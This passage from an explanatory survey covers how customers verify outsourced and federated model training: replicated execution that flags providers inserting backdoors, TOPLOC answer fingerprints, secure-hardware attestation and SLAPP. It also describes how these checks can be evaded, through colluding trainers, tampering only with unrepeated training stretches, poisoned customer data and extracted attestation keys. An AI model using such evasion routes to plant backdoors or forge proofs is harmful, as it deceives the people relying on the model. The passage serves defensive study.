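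Two trainers that each take 67 per cent longer use about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run, while Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs use 10,000 times or more. RepOps works only when each trainer uses a single graphics processor and 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train large models on many processors and with fewer bits per number. The guarantee also fails if all the trainers collude, or if an attacker has broken into the data centre they share.

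A customer can save money by duplicating only parts of the training run. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide training into short stretches and send randomly chosen ones to several cloud providers. The method measures how far apart the returned models are and does not require them to be identical. Honest providers' models should be close together, while the model from a provider that is also training in a backdoor should be farther away.

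In a test where half of the providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6 per cent of them. It also worked with only three providers. The researchers assume that malicious providers do not collude or use the same backdoor, and a provider could escape detection if it tampered only with stretches of training that nobody else repeated.

As with proofs of training, poisoned examples in the customer's own dataset go unnoticed, because every honest trainer learns the same backdoor.

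### Checking strangers' answers

Re-running is especially fast when the work to check is text that a model has generated, because the model writes one word at a time but a verifier can process the finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Strangers' machines used the current model to write answers, and the project trained the model on those answers. The project used a method called TOPLOC to check that the machines had used the right model.

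In TOPLOC, the machine sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values along with its answers. The fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar values, so small rounding differences do not matter. An ordinary hash would change completely if one digit differed. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the fingerprints are less than a thousandth the size of the values. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

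In *INTELLECT-2*, checking answers was up to 100 times faster than writing them, and verifiers could save more time by checking a random sample. Machine owners earned rewards for valid batches and paid penalties for invalid ones. Suppose cheating on a batch saves an owner one dollar, the penalty is 20 dollars and the project checks one batch in ten. The owner would then pay an average penalty of two dollars for each dollar saved by cheating.

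Penalties deter people who cheat for money, but a saboteur may be willing to accept them. A fingerprint can't detect the attack by Blagoev and colleagues that makes answers longer, because the model did write that text. *INTELLECT-2* also checks how machines sampled their answers and whether the data look sensible, which might make this kind of selection harder.

### How secure hardware vouches for a program

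Some processors have a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or change, even if an attacker controls the operating system. It holds a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. In a process called attestation, the processor uses the secret key to sign a statement about which program it ran.

A proof of execution extends this to the program's result. (Despite the name, it is a signed statement, not a mathematical proof.) Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, describe the usual procedure for small devices such as sensors:

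1. The server asks the device to run a certain program and sends a random number, so that the device cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The device runs the program from beginning to end.
3. The protected area signs the program's code, the random number and the result.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the code with the program it expected.

This works for a program that takes one sensor reading and reports it, but not for federated training, because the classic version allows neither outside inputs nor data from earlier runs. A client needs the server's current model, the number of epochs and the learning rate as inputs. It also trains on readings collected over days or weeks, which the server is not supposed to see. If malware changed the stored readings before training, the device could run the correct program on altered data.

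### From the sensor to the update

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes therefore propose a stateful proof of execution, which also requires that the inputs be authentic and that any stored data come from an earlier run with its own valid proof.

Suppose a thermostat records 19 degrees at eight o'clock and 20 at nine, and an approved program adds each reading to a stored dataset. If malware changes the 19 to 40, the dataset no longer matches what the approved program stored, and the device cannot produce a valid proof when it trains. If nobody has changed the data, the proof shows the server that the update came from real sensor readings and the prescribed training, without revealing the readings.

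A proof of training alone would accept the 40. The stateful version stops malware from flipping labels, stamping triggers or inventing data if an approved program collects both the readings and the labels. It also stops scaled updates.

The researchers built their system, SLAPP, on TrustZone-M, a security feature that many cheap microcontrollers already have. They made three versions with different kinds of cryptography, one of which should resist quantum computers, and report that each adds little running time and memory. However, such chips can train only very small models.

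SLAPP's guarantee covers data only from the sensor onward, as with a camera that signs its pictures. If someone holds a cup of hot coffee next to a thermostat, the device will correctly prove that it measured 40 degrees. Such tricks require physical access or the owner's cooperation, so an attacker can no longer poison thousands of devices at once with the same malware. That is a real gain for federations of consumer devices, where one software flaw may affect every device of the same type. But SLAPP assumes that the approved program has no exploitable bugs, and it does not cover physical attacks on the chip.

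### When the attacker owns the machine

Physical attacks matter because the hired trainer or client being checked usually owns the secure hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could place an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and learn secrets from the protected area. Some of these attacks extracted attestation keys, which let an attacker falsely certify that a machine ran the agreed program. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such attacks.

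Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one graphics processor. The attacker can do this on a machine in its own building, and a single success lets it forge results until someone notices and revokes the key. A cryptographic proof doesn't have this weakness, because the prover holds no secret that would let it prove a false statement.

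The risk is smaller if the trainer rents processors from a large cloud company, because the trainer then cannot easily open the server. The customer can rely on the cloud company's physical security as well as the manufacturer's chip, but has to trust both companies.

### Cost, privacy and trust

The table compares the methods for someone who receives a trained model or an update.

| Method | Cost | Who sees the training data | What the recipient relies on |
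|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | 1,000 to 10,000 times the training or more, by published estimates | Only the trainer | The cryptography |
| Proof-of-learning | Large logs, plus repeating selected steps | The verifier | Nobody finding a cheap forgery |
| Seeds and memorisation tests | From 1.3% of the training, plus repeating suspicious steps | The verifier | Models briefly memorising their data |
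| Audit with logged rounding | 20 to 40% more for GPT-2, plus a full repeat if challenged | The auditor | A competent auditor and a reason to call one |
| Refereed delegation | At least twice the training; about 3.3 times for a small Llama model | Every trainer and the referee | One honest trainer |
| Secure hardware | Little for sensors; some loss of speed on graphics processors | Only the protected program | The manufacturer, and nobody opening the chip |

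Refereed delegation suits a customer that supplies its own data and is willing to share it with a second provider. By paying a few times the price of training, the customer can detect skipped steps, edited weights and backdoors that a trainer adds on its own.

Hospitals in a federation have fewer options, because re-running the training would mean giving an auditor the patient scans they joined the federation to avoid sharing. They could use secure hardware, but each hospital would then have to trust a chip in a rival's server room. A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip, but generating one could take days per round at Kaizen's speed.
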